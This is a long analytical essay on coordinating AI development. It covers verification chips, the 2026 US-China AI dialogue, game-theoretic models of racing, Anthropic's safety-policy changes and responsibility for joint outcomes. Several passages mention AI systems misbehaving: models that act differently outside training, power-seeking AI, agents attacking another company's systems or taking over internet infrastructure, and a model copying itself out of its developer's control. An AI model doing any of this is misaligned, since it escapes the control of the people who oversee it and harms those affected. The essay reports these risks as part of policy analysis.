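AI chips could provide evidence of compliance. *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips fitted with a tamper-resistant processor that could certify facts about the chip's work, such as whether a training run followed agreed rules, without revealing everything else. Countries would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together or have each side supply overlapping parts. They would also need to oversee production and track older chips that lack the processor.

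Random testing could make large-scale tampering risky. If inspectors examined one finished chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips. That is about twice the detection probability that deters cheating in Gan's example. Testing would not help against a secret stock of ordinary chips. Inspectors would also have to discover the tampering early enough for the other side to respond.

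Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two states would keep such an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and if it does not, the state that broke the agreement wins with probability p. Neither state breaks it if

U × (1 − c) × p < 1.

For U = 1.5 and c = 10%, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74. If U rises to 2, p has to be below 0.56, so even a slight head start would tempt a party to cheat. With U still at 2, raising c to 33% increases the limit on p to about 0.75. If c is above 1 − 1/U, the agreement holds even when the first to cheat is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, which is correct only when U = 2.

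The condition also shows why a leading state may refuse to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement and U is 1.5, it does better by racing unless c is at least 17%. The follower could offer concessions that make cooperation worth more to the leader.

The result depends on the assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The values of U and c are also judgements. The 10% figure is partly based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

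In a "ruleset" agreement, the chips would also block forbidden work, and nobody could change the rules without the consent of all or most of the parties. The hardware would then provide the kind of enforcement that cooperative game theory assumes. But a state that found a way around the restrictions would be free to race while its rivals were still bound by them, which raises p. If the chips only verify compliance, the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases, even though it gives nobody the power to stop a breach. But it leaves both sides with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be especially fast.

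### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which would have to make such an agreement, began formal talks on AI in September 2026. The first exchange took place within their trade negotiations, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *Urgent* (2026) that they also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and planned the next round of talks for November. The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

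Progress in November was modest. On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each side had heard the other's views in technical-level talks and that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). At about the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

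President Donald Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not explain how either country would check this, and he said the competition for AI supremacy would continue. On the day of the meeting, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

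At the start of December 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and a shared statement about military decisions. None of these limits how fast anyone develops AI. The leaders expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel could still matter for a later agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. He says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The channel would shorten the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if the reports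 revealed something about the capability of hidden models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, a concern close to Coe and Vaynman's.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. This fits Gan's finding that agreement is hardest between close rivals.

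The US Commerce Department also tightened its export controls on 16 November, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its initial catch-up time, so such controls would give a later agreement slightly more time. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, though Bessent believes the country is many years behind.

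## Can one actor solve the problem alone?

By December 2026, talks between the United States and China had set no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so it matters whether a single actor could secure a safe outcome without an agreement. In the running example, no single actor can. More hopeful people change one of the example's assumptions. Some expect a leading developer to win the race and then hold everyone else back. Others expect one government to control its own developers and the chips that foreign developers need. Still others point out that an actor with enough to gain from safety might pay for everyone's restraint.

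### A developer that wins and then restrains the rest

The case for a winning developer rests on four premises:

1. One developer can gain a lead that no rival can close.
2. It will still control its own systems at that point.
3. Those systems will let it stop every other developer, at home and abroad, from building dangerous AI.
4. It will use this power to restrain others, and governments will let it.

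The easiest premise to defend is that one developer could gain a lasting lead. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow until it is permanent. Amodei (2026), who heads the developer Anthropic, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process is starting across the industry. The argument for acting alone also has force because a careful developer that stands aside may let a careless one lead instead.

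We can use the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, applied earlier to two states, to calculate what a careful developer gains and loses by trying to win. Suppose its only rival in the race is equally capable, and a win by the rival would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Technological uncertainty σ is again 0.1.

| Risk the careful developer accepts | Its chance of winning | Its chance of winning safely | Overall chance of catastrophe |
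|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (races) | 50% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 27% | 26% | 12% |
| 0% (pauses) | 18% | 18% | 12% |

Racing more than doubles the developer's chance of winning safely but raises the overall risk of catastrophe. Whether it should race depends on how bad a rival's safe victory would be. If the developer values a catastrophe at 0 and its own safe victory at 1, it should race unless a rival's safe victory is worth at least 0.9. Many executives would put that value lower, so they find the argument for racing persuasive. The rival does too, since each developer believes it is the more careful one, though at most one of them can be right.

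Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute the other premises as well as the lead. They write about states, but most of their argument also applies to companies. They argue that at most one party can win the race, and the others will have added to the danger for nothing. Some analysts they cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures against an attack on a country's nuclear deterrent could defeat even a superintelligence.

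The assumption that an actor can control its AI is even weaker. Trainers can see what an AI system does but mostly not why, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. A race also leaves developers less time to find such problems. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

Governments are unlikely to stand aside while one actor takes a decisive lead in AI. States have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival they feared was about to pull ahead in this way. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. The researchers still think a state might risk an attack if it could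 see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. That danger would then be greatest just as the leader was gaining its advantage.

In the running example, government A can order A1 to stop, so A1 needs that government's consent or the strength to defy it in order to win. With consent, the plan depends on what government A wants. Without consent, a private company would be overriding its own state and then government B, and few people who want a careful developer to win intend that.

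### Acting on one's own judgment

Even a developer that wants only what is best for everyone can go wrong by acting alone. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several actors share a goal, each can take some step without the others, and each judges for itself whether the step would do good. The most optimistic actor decides for the group, so the step happens more often than it should.

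Suppose developers could each use a powerful AI system to shut down rivals, and the true value of doing so is −1. Each developer estimates the value with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1, and acts if its estimate is positive. A single developer acts by mistake 16% of the time. With three developers, the chance that at least one acts is 40%, and with ten it is 82%. Three developers could bring the chance back down to 16% if each acted only on an estimate above about 0.6. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted but did not.

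The calculation assumes that developers make errors independently. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities probably make similar mistakes, so adding more of them raises the risk less than these figures suggest.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one of several actors can stop development. Government B, K and B1 itself can each stop B1's work alone. If that work were in fact harmless and each of the three independently had a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would stop it about 40% of the time. Giving more actors the power to halt development therefore makes mistaken halts more likely, though that may be acceptable when the danger is irreversible.

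### A government that also commands the chips

In the baseline example, government A and K together are a sufficient coalition. If government A can also order K to stop delivering chips to B1, it can secure the safe outcome alone. This holds only if government A has authority over both its own developers and a supplier abroad, B1 has no other source of chips, and government A wants to use both powers.

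Government A's power index therefore rises from 13/30 to 41/60. Government A now makes the coalition sufficient by joining, unless A1, A2 and at least one of government B, K and B1 have joined before it. In a random order, three given actors all come before government A with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/5 and five with probability 1/6. The probability that the coalition is already sufficient is therefore 3/4 − 3/5 + 1/6 = 19/60, and government A's index is 1 − 19/60 = 41/60.

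| Actor | Baseline | Government A commands K | B1 has another source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 43% | 68% | 37% |
| A1 and A2, each | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Government B and B1, each | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| K | 10% | 2% | 0% |

K keeps 2% because it can still refuse to deliver on its own initiative. If K were simply a branch of government A, the index would be 70%. The number of sufficient coalitions rises from 35 to 39, and other actors can now prevent the safe outcome only if government A fails to act.

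If B1 can buy from another supplier, government A's index falls below the baseline, and power shifts to government B and B1 (last column).

Chip supply is rarely all or nothing. Suppose that in the additive game B1's gain of 2.5 from racing shrinks in proportion to the chips it can get, while the harm it does to itself stays at 1. B1 will race as long as smugglers, resellers and rented data centres provide more than 40% of the chips it wants. If the harm shrinks in proportion too, B1 never has a reason to stop and races more slowly instead.

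B1 could also steal a model that A1 has already trained, which would save it most of the chips it needs for training. Anthropic (2026), explaining changes to its safety policy, cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND calls the standard that would stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Government A can order A1 to protect its models, but it can't guarantee that the protection will work.

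Denying B1 chips also takes time. If B1's stock of chips doubles every six months and a ban takes six months to enforce, B1 will have twice as many chips when the ban takes effect as when it learned of it. In the longer term, the ban gives country B a reason to build its own chip industry. Command of K therefore looks more like a way to gain time than a permanent solution. Government A's domestic policy during that time also matters, because in Gan's scenario a domestic slowdown that let the follower catch up raised the risk for everyone.

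The most doubtful premise is about what government A wants. If the governments have the payoffs from the example of competing regulators, each gains 2.5 for every developer racing in its territory and loses h for every developer racing anywhere.

| Government A's orders | Its payoff | If h = 2 | If h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 3h | −1 | −4 |
| A1 and A2 hold back | −h | −2 | −3 |
| K refuses chips to B1 | 5 − 2h | 1 | −1 |
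| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When h is below 2.5, government A does best by cutting off B1 and letting its own companies race. The outcome is unsafe even though government A could have made it safe. Government B is also worse off than in an open race (−4 instead of −3.5 at h = 2), so it has a reason to retaliate. When h is above 2.5, government A restrains everyone, but government B would restrain B1 anyway if it judged the danger the same way. Command of K therefore determines whether the outcome is safe only when the danger is large and government B underestimates it.

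A government that treats AI as a contest between countries has another reason to cut off B1 and let its own developers race. President Trump, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, insists that the United States is leading China in AI and will stay ahead. Taiwan is a target because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

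Command of K is useful even when it works only part of the time. If government A's orders at home always succeed and K's refusal holds B1 back 60% of the time, the outcome is safe 60% of the time. If government B also orders restraint half the time, independently of K, the outcome is safe 80% of the time. A second actor can therefore prevent some of the remaining failures when more effort by government A may not.

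### An actor that would pay for everyone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide goods that would benefit all their members. He made an exception for a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains so much that it would provide the good even if it bore the whole cost. If the world were a privileged group with respect to AI safety, free-riding would be unfair but harmless.

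The argument holds only if one actor's own benefit exceeds the full cost, its spending can buy the result, and the people it pays keep their side of the bargain. With the payoffs used above, government A would pay B1 the 1.5 it wants for holding back if h is above 1.5, and would restrain A1 and A2 if h is above 2.5. Above 2.5, it would secure the whole outcome at its own expense. Between 1.5 and 2.5, it would pay B1 to stop while its own developers raced. This is the same unsafe result that command of K produced, though reached through payment.

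Paying developers not to race is hard when a single racer is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost the payer 30 and each developer wants 1.5 to hold back. It is worth paying up to 20 developers, but paying only 19 out of 20 achieves nothing, so the last one can demand much more. A standing offer also gives new companies a reason to start racing to collect the payment.

The argument that one actor is enough works much better for safety research. In the best-shot game, one careful developer can protect everyone, and it gains by holding back even though the other two race. Something like this already happens when a company publishes a safety technique that its rivals can copy. But the technique protects people only if the rivals use it. If using it slows them down or loses them customers, the problem again becomes one of restraint, and one actor cannot exercise restraint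 for the others.

### A handful of people

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, suggests that a few actors would be enough, rather than one or all of them. She names four heads of companies who warn about the dangers of AI while building it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She questions whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four decided on it together. She adds China's leader as a fifth necessary person and doubts that he is beyond reason or incentives. In her view, people who call coordination infeasible have not explained what would stop these five.

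The running example supports her on the number of actors needed, since one of the six minimal sufficient coalitions has only three members, A1, A2 and government B. But all three have to agree. If five people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only 33% of the time.

The response to Amodei's September essay gave some evidence of what other AI company leaders would agree to. Altman said that the industry needed to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither statement fully endorsed the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.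 Holding capabilities back would help against misuse by customers but would do little about incidents like those at OpenAI, which happened during internal training and testing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to company heads at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he grants that Amodei's concern may be sincere. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. In the example, if A1 designed a slowdown while it was ahead, the slowdown might preserve its lead, which would give A2 and B1 a reason to refuse.

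Grace also assumes that her five could work out how to verify and police a pause. People inside the companies are less sure. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, who write that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create those tools, but do not yet ask for a slowdown. This answers part of Grace's question, since part of the difficulty is that nobody has done this work, which her five people are well placed to fund.

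Her list is also short. It leaves out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who wants the United States to move faster and its rivals to slow down. It would need another name for every developer that catches up.

### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the AI developers about what it will do without its rivals. Its policy on catastrophic risk, first published in 2023, implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, withdrew that promise, citing a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

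The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to act on the recommendations only in certain situations. In this policy, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Whatever rivals do | To keep at least its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |
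| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
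| The race is close and some rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the situation that worries people most. In the running example, A1 would have to delay if it were far ahead, or if it had strong evidence that both A2 and B1 were careful. Evidence about B1 is the hardest to get because B1 is in another country.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, that Anthropic's earlier policy also had an escape clause. Under that policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards but could lower them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

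The difference matters in an assurance game. If A1, A2 and B1 play the weakest-link game and all adopt the earlier rule, they start by holding back and continue because nobody sees a rival racing. If all adopt the new rule, each races until it sees evidence that the others are careful, so all three keep racing. Both results are equilibria, and the default determines which one they reach. The clause about a clear lead would end the race only when one developer is well ahead.

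Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep. The earlier policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. But they argue that an actual pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act, and they worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

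The policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger its models add to what others already pose. If that reasoning plays a major part, the board and a separate trust must approve the report. In the weakest-link game, a developer that joins a race already under way adds no harm, so all three developers could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. This leaves it unclear who is responsible for the result.

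Anthropic has not since returned to an unconditional promise. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

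### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without halting their training. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasons for acting are that AI is speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

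His plan has one step for a company acting alone, one for the industry and one for the world. The steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
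3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the running example, the evaluators give A2 and B1 a better view of A1 but don't add to what A1 can guarantee, since A1 could always hold itself back. An agreement between A1 and A2, or a law passed by government A, makes country A safe but leaves B1 racing. Only coordination between governments A and B completes a sufficient coalition. Under the plan, therefore, neither Anthropic nor the United States can secure the outcome alone.

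Amodei still accepts part of the argument for controlling chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against model theft. These measures would make it safer for American developers to slow down, because China would take longer to catch up. They would have the opposite effect if the American government used the time to extend its lead.

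In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and he proposed five elements for a law:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier

He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a promise to act alone, and Anthropic itself decides whether the condition has been met.

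The same essay describes how one company can influence others without the power to bind them. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits it works best for a leader, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

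Some evidence supports the effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. These policies covered practices that a company could manage on its own. Anthropic says that it introduced its current protections at reasonable cost but that the stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. In the additive game, a good reputation would have to be worth 1.5 to a rival before the rival stopped racing.

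### What the safety policies leave out

Other developers' policies have a similar limit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that they concentrate on prevention. They specify tests, thresholds and conditions for release, which govern decisions inside one organisation. They do not set out how developers, cloud providers, regulators and operators of essential services would act together if prevention failed. These actors have no common vocabulary for failures that spread from one field to another, no agreed order of escalation, and no way to know in advance what the others will do when a threshold is crossed.

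One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. No company's thresholds clearly cover this case. He attributes this gap to incentives, because a company that prepares for such events bears the full burden but shares the benefit with everyone. His account of the policies is partly out of date, since he relies on Anthropic's 2023 version when he describes firm commitments to halt.

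Uncertainty makes the gap worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups could avoid a simulated climate disaster by contributing enough money. When players did not know the exact threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood what was at stake. Anthropic describes a similar problem with its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but longer studies gave no clear answer, so Anthropic had a weak case for asking others to act.

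Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan describing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to follow the plan. He thinks this could start within one country or among a few companies, because it requires compatible procedures but not a worldwide agreement.

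The register would help most in an assurance game. In the additive game, B1 could honestly file a plan to keep racing, which would only confirm the others' fears. A bond would change B1's choice if B1 would forfeit more than 1.5 by racing, but someone would need the power to make B1 post it.

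## Defining the problem by its outcome

Anthropic's safety policy and Mengesha's proposed register both divide AI safety into tasks for separate organisations. Another approach counts governance as successful when the joint outcome lies in an acceptable set, whichever actors bring it about.

In the running example, the acceptable set contains only the outcome in which nobody races, whether B1 holds back by choice or because government B or K stops it. If g(s) is the outcome that a combination of choices s produces and S is the acceptable set, governance succeeds when g(s) is in S. The set can also limit a risk, for example by allowing any combination of choices that keeps the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

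A list of duties instead gives each actor a range of permitted choices, and an actor meets its duty if its own choice falls within that range. The list guarantees success only if every combination of permitted choices leads to an outcome in S.

### How everyone can comply and the outcome still be bad

The case for defining the problem by its outcome has five steps:

1. Whether the outcome is acceptable depends on the choices of all the actors together.
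2. An actor meets its duty, or fails to, through its own choices alone.
3. The people who write the duties have to assume how many actors there will be and how the others will behave, and no single actor can make those assumptions come true.
4. If an assumption turns out to be wrong, every actor can meet its duty while the joint outcome falls outside the acceptable set.
5. Universal compliance therefore does not guarantee success, and the test of governance has to be the joint outcome itself.

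Suppose, for example, that the six actors have these duties.

| Actor | Duty | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Government A | Control the developers in its territory | Orders A1 and A2 to hold back |
| A1 and A2 | Obey the order | Hold back |
| Government B | Make its developers assess and report their risks | Passes a law to that effect |
| B1 | Assess and report its risks | Files its reports and races |
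| K | Obey its own country's export law, which allows the sale | Delivers chips to B1 |

All six actors comply, but the outcome is unsafe because B1 races. Government B's law is too weak, and one can see that only by looking at the joint outcome.

Better coverage does not always solve the problem. Suppose each developer independently creates some chance of a catastrophe, and the acceptable limit for the total is 10%. Three developers stay within it if each keeps its own risk to 3.45%. If a fourth developer enters and obeys the same 3.45% limit, the total can rise to 13%, and with ten developers it can reach 30%. The per-developer limit can also be needlessly strict. If the three developers created risks of 5%, 2% and 2%, the total would be only 8.8%, yet the first developer would exceed its limit.

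Defenders of duties can dispute the third step. A worldwide rule that nobody may race covers newcomers and makes no assumption about what others do, so if everyone obeyed it, the outcome would be safe. One duty would also be enough if a single actor could secure the safe outcome alone, though no actor in the baseline example can. The claim that no list of duties could guarantee success is therefore too strong. The argument still applies to existing lists, which cover some developers in some countries and were written without knowledge of the total risk.

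### Choosing the outcome first

In implementation theory, economists start with the outcomes society wants and then work out which rules would lead self-interested actors to produce them. In the standard set-up, which Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) describe in *Implementation Theory*, a "social choice rule" lists the acceptable outcomes for each state of the world, such as each level of danger. A planner does not know the true state, but the actors do. The planner designs a mechanism, which specifies what each actor can report and which outcome follows from each combination of reports.

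A mechanism implements the rule if, in every state, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones. A weaker version, which is enough for AI governance, requires only that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium outcome is acceptable. The weakest-link game has one equilibrium in which all three developers hold back and another in which all three race. A policy that leaves both in place does not meet the weaker requirement, even if everyone hopes for the first.

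*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999, in circulation since 1977) shows that a planner can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. Under a monotonic rule, an outcome that is acceptable in one state must also be acceptable in a second state if no actor ranks it lower against any alternative there. The condition is necessary because an actor with no reason to deviate in the first state still has none in the second, so the old equilibrium survives.

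With at least three actors, monotonicity is sufficient if the rule also satisfies "no veto power", which requires an outcome to count as acceptable whenever all actors but one rank it first. Maskin's proof constructs a mechanism in which each actor names a state, an outcome and a whole number:

- If everyone names the same state and the same acceptable outcome, the planner carries it out.
- If exactly one actor disagrees, the planner adopts that actor's proposal only if, in the state the others named, the dissenter would like it no better than the agreed outcome. A dissenter can therefore gain only if the others have misreported the state.
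- In all other cases, the numbers determine whose proposal wins. Almost any actor that dislikes the result can change its number and get its own way, so disagreement is an equilibrium only when nearly everyone already has a favourite outcome.

Suppose a planner wants to allow racing when the danger from AI is mild and ban it when the danger is severe, but only the three developers know which it is. Each gains 2.5 by racing, and each racer costs every developer 0.2 in the mild state and 0.6 in the severe state. If all three race, each gets 1.9 in the mild state and 0.7 in the severe state, and under a ban each gets 0. The developers prefer racing in both states, so the planner's rule violates monotonicity. No mechanism that chooses between these two outcomes can lead them to reveal the danger, however much worse the severe state is for the public.

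The planner can learn how severe the danger is by offering each developer a payment of 1 under a ban. All three then prefer the ban in the severe state, where racing is worth 0.7, and prefer racing in the mild state, where it is worth 1.9. This works only because the danger harms the developers. If the harm fell entirely on the public, the planner would need a report from someone whose preferences depend on the danger, such as a body that represents the public.

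Adding that body as a fourth actor violates the no-veto-power condition, because three of the four actors rank racing first even when the danger is severe. Maskin's second theorem therefore does not guarantee that the rule can be implemented. The planner could still implement it by letting the public's representative decide. *Nash implementation without no-veto power* (Benoît and Ok, 2008) shows more generally that a planner can do without the condition if the mechanism may use chance or promise awards, though in equilibrium it uses neither.

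The theory leaves one large gap for AI governance because it assumes a planner who lacks information but can carry out whatever outcome the mechanism selects. If nobody should race in any state, the problem is trivial for such a planner, who can ignore all reports and order everyone to stop. The running example has no such planner. Maskin and Sjostrom also point out that some mechanisms rely on very bad outcomes when actors deviate, and that these mechanisms fail if the actors can renegotiate afterwards. The ten developers faced the same difficulty when they threatened to race unless everyone signed their agreement.

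### Whose acceptable set?

Someone has to choose the set S, and actors rank outcomes differently. In the example of competing regulators, government B, which has one developer, starts to prefer strict rules everywhere at a lower level of harm than government A, which has two. If each racing developer does 1.2 units of harm to each country (h = 1.2), the two governments disagree about whether a safe outcome is worth having.

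The weak Pareto rule, which looks neutral, accepts every outcome unless all parties would prefer the same alternative. Maskin and Sjostrom note that it satisfies both of Maskin's conditions. But at h = 1.2 it accepts the race, because government A gets 1.4 when both governments are lax and 0 when both are strict.

Voting on the set also has problems. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting method can produce at least three different results and voters may hold any strict ranking, the method either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a points system in the eighteenth century, intended it only for "honest men".

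The best reply is that parties can agree on which outcomes to rule out without agreeing on how to rank outcomes. Government A may most want its own companies to lead, and government B may want the same for B1, yet both could rule out a world in which nobody controls the systems. The evidence on how far such agreement extends is mixed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared in only 27% of the answers, followed by the centralisation of power at 24%. The specialists also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

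People who prefer duties face the same difficulty, though less visibly, because every list of duties reflects someone's judgment about which outcomes are tolerable. The objection is therefore a serious obstacle to agreement, but it is not a reason to prefer duties.

### Who answers for a joint result?

If success is defined for a group as a whole, there may be no single actor who is responsible for failure. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider it too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible, and they analyse the problem with game theory.

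In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met. The person must have been able to act deliberately. Their action must have been a cause of the outcome, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions sufficient to produce it. And they must have had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

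In the weakest-link game, if all three developers race, each one's racing is enough by itself to cause the harm, and each could have held back. All three are therefore responsible under this test, and none can excuse itself by reporting a marginal risk of zero.

The test also has limits, because it can leave a "responsibility void", an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who forgot to agree where to meet and went to different places. Each thought the other equally likely to go to either place, so neither had a choice that made missing the other less likely. Governments A and B would be in the same position if each had to propose either a cap treaty or an inspection treaty, each thought the other equally likely to propose either, and the two proposals then differed.

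A void could also arise in an AI race in two more worrying ways. First, if the public accepted that no company could reasonably be expected to hold back alone, all three developers would have the same excuse. Braham and van Hees set this case aside by assuming that every alternative open to a person is reasonable. Second, nobody would be responsible if each developer had good but mistaken grounds for giving a disaster zero probability. Braham and van Hees think voids of this second kind are rare in committees, but they do not make that claim about other settings. They cite the Bhopal gas leak and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as cases in which a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility.

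Responsibility is "fragmented" when different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. Braham and van Hees's main theorem is that a procedure which never leaves a void and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator, an agent who can force any outcome. The running example has no dictator, so some combination of choices and beliefs must produce a void or fragmentation. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids.

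Fragmentation is harmless in the case where every actor met its duty. An investigator could work out that B1, government B and K are all responsible for B1's racing, since each could have prevented it, and that government A is responsible for the restraint of A1 and A2. It is harder to decide what to do to the three actors responsible for the racing when none of them has broken a rule.

### The accountability horizon

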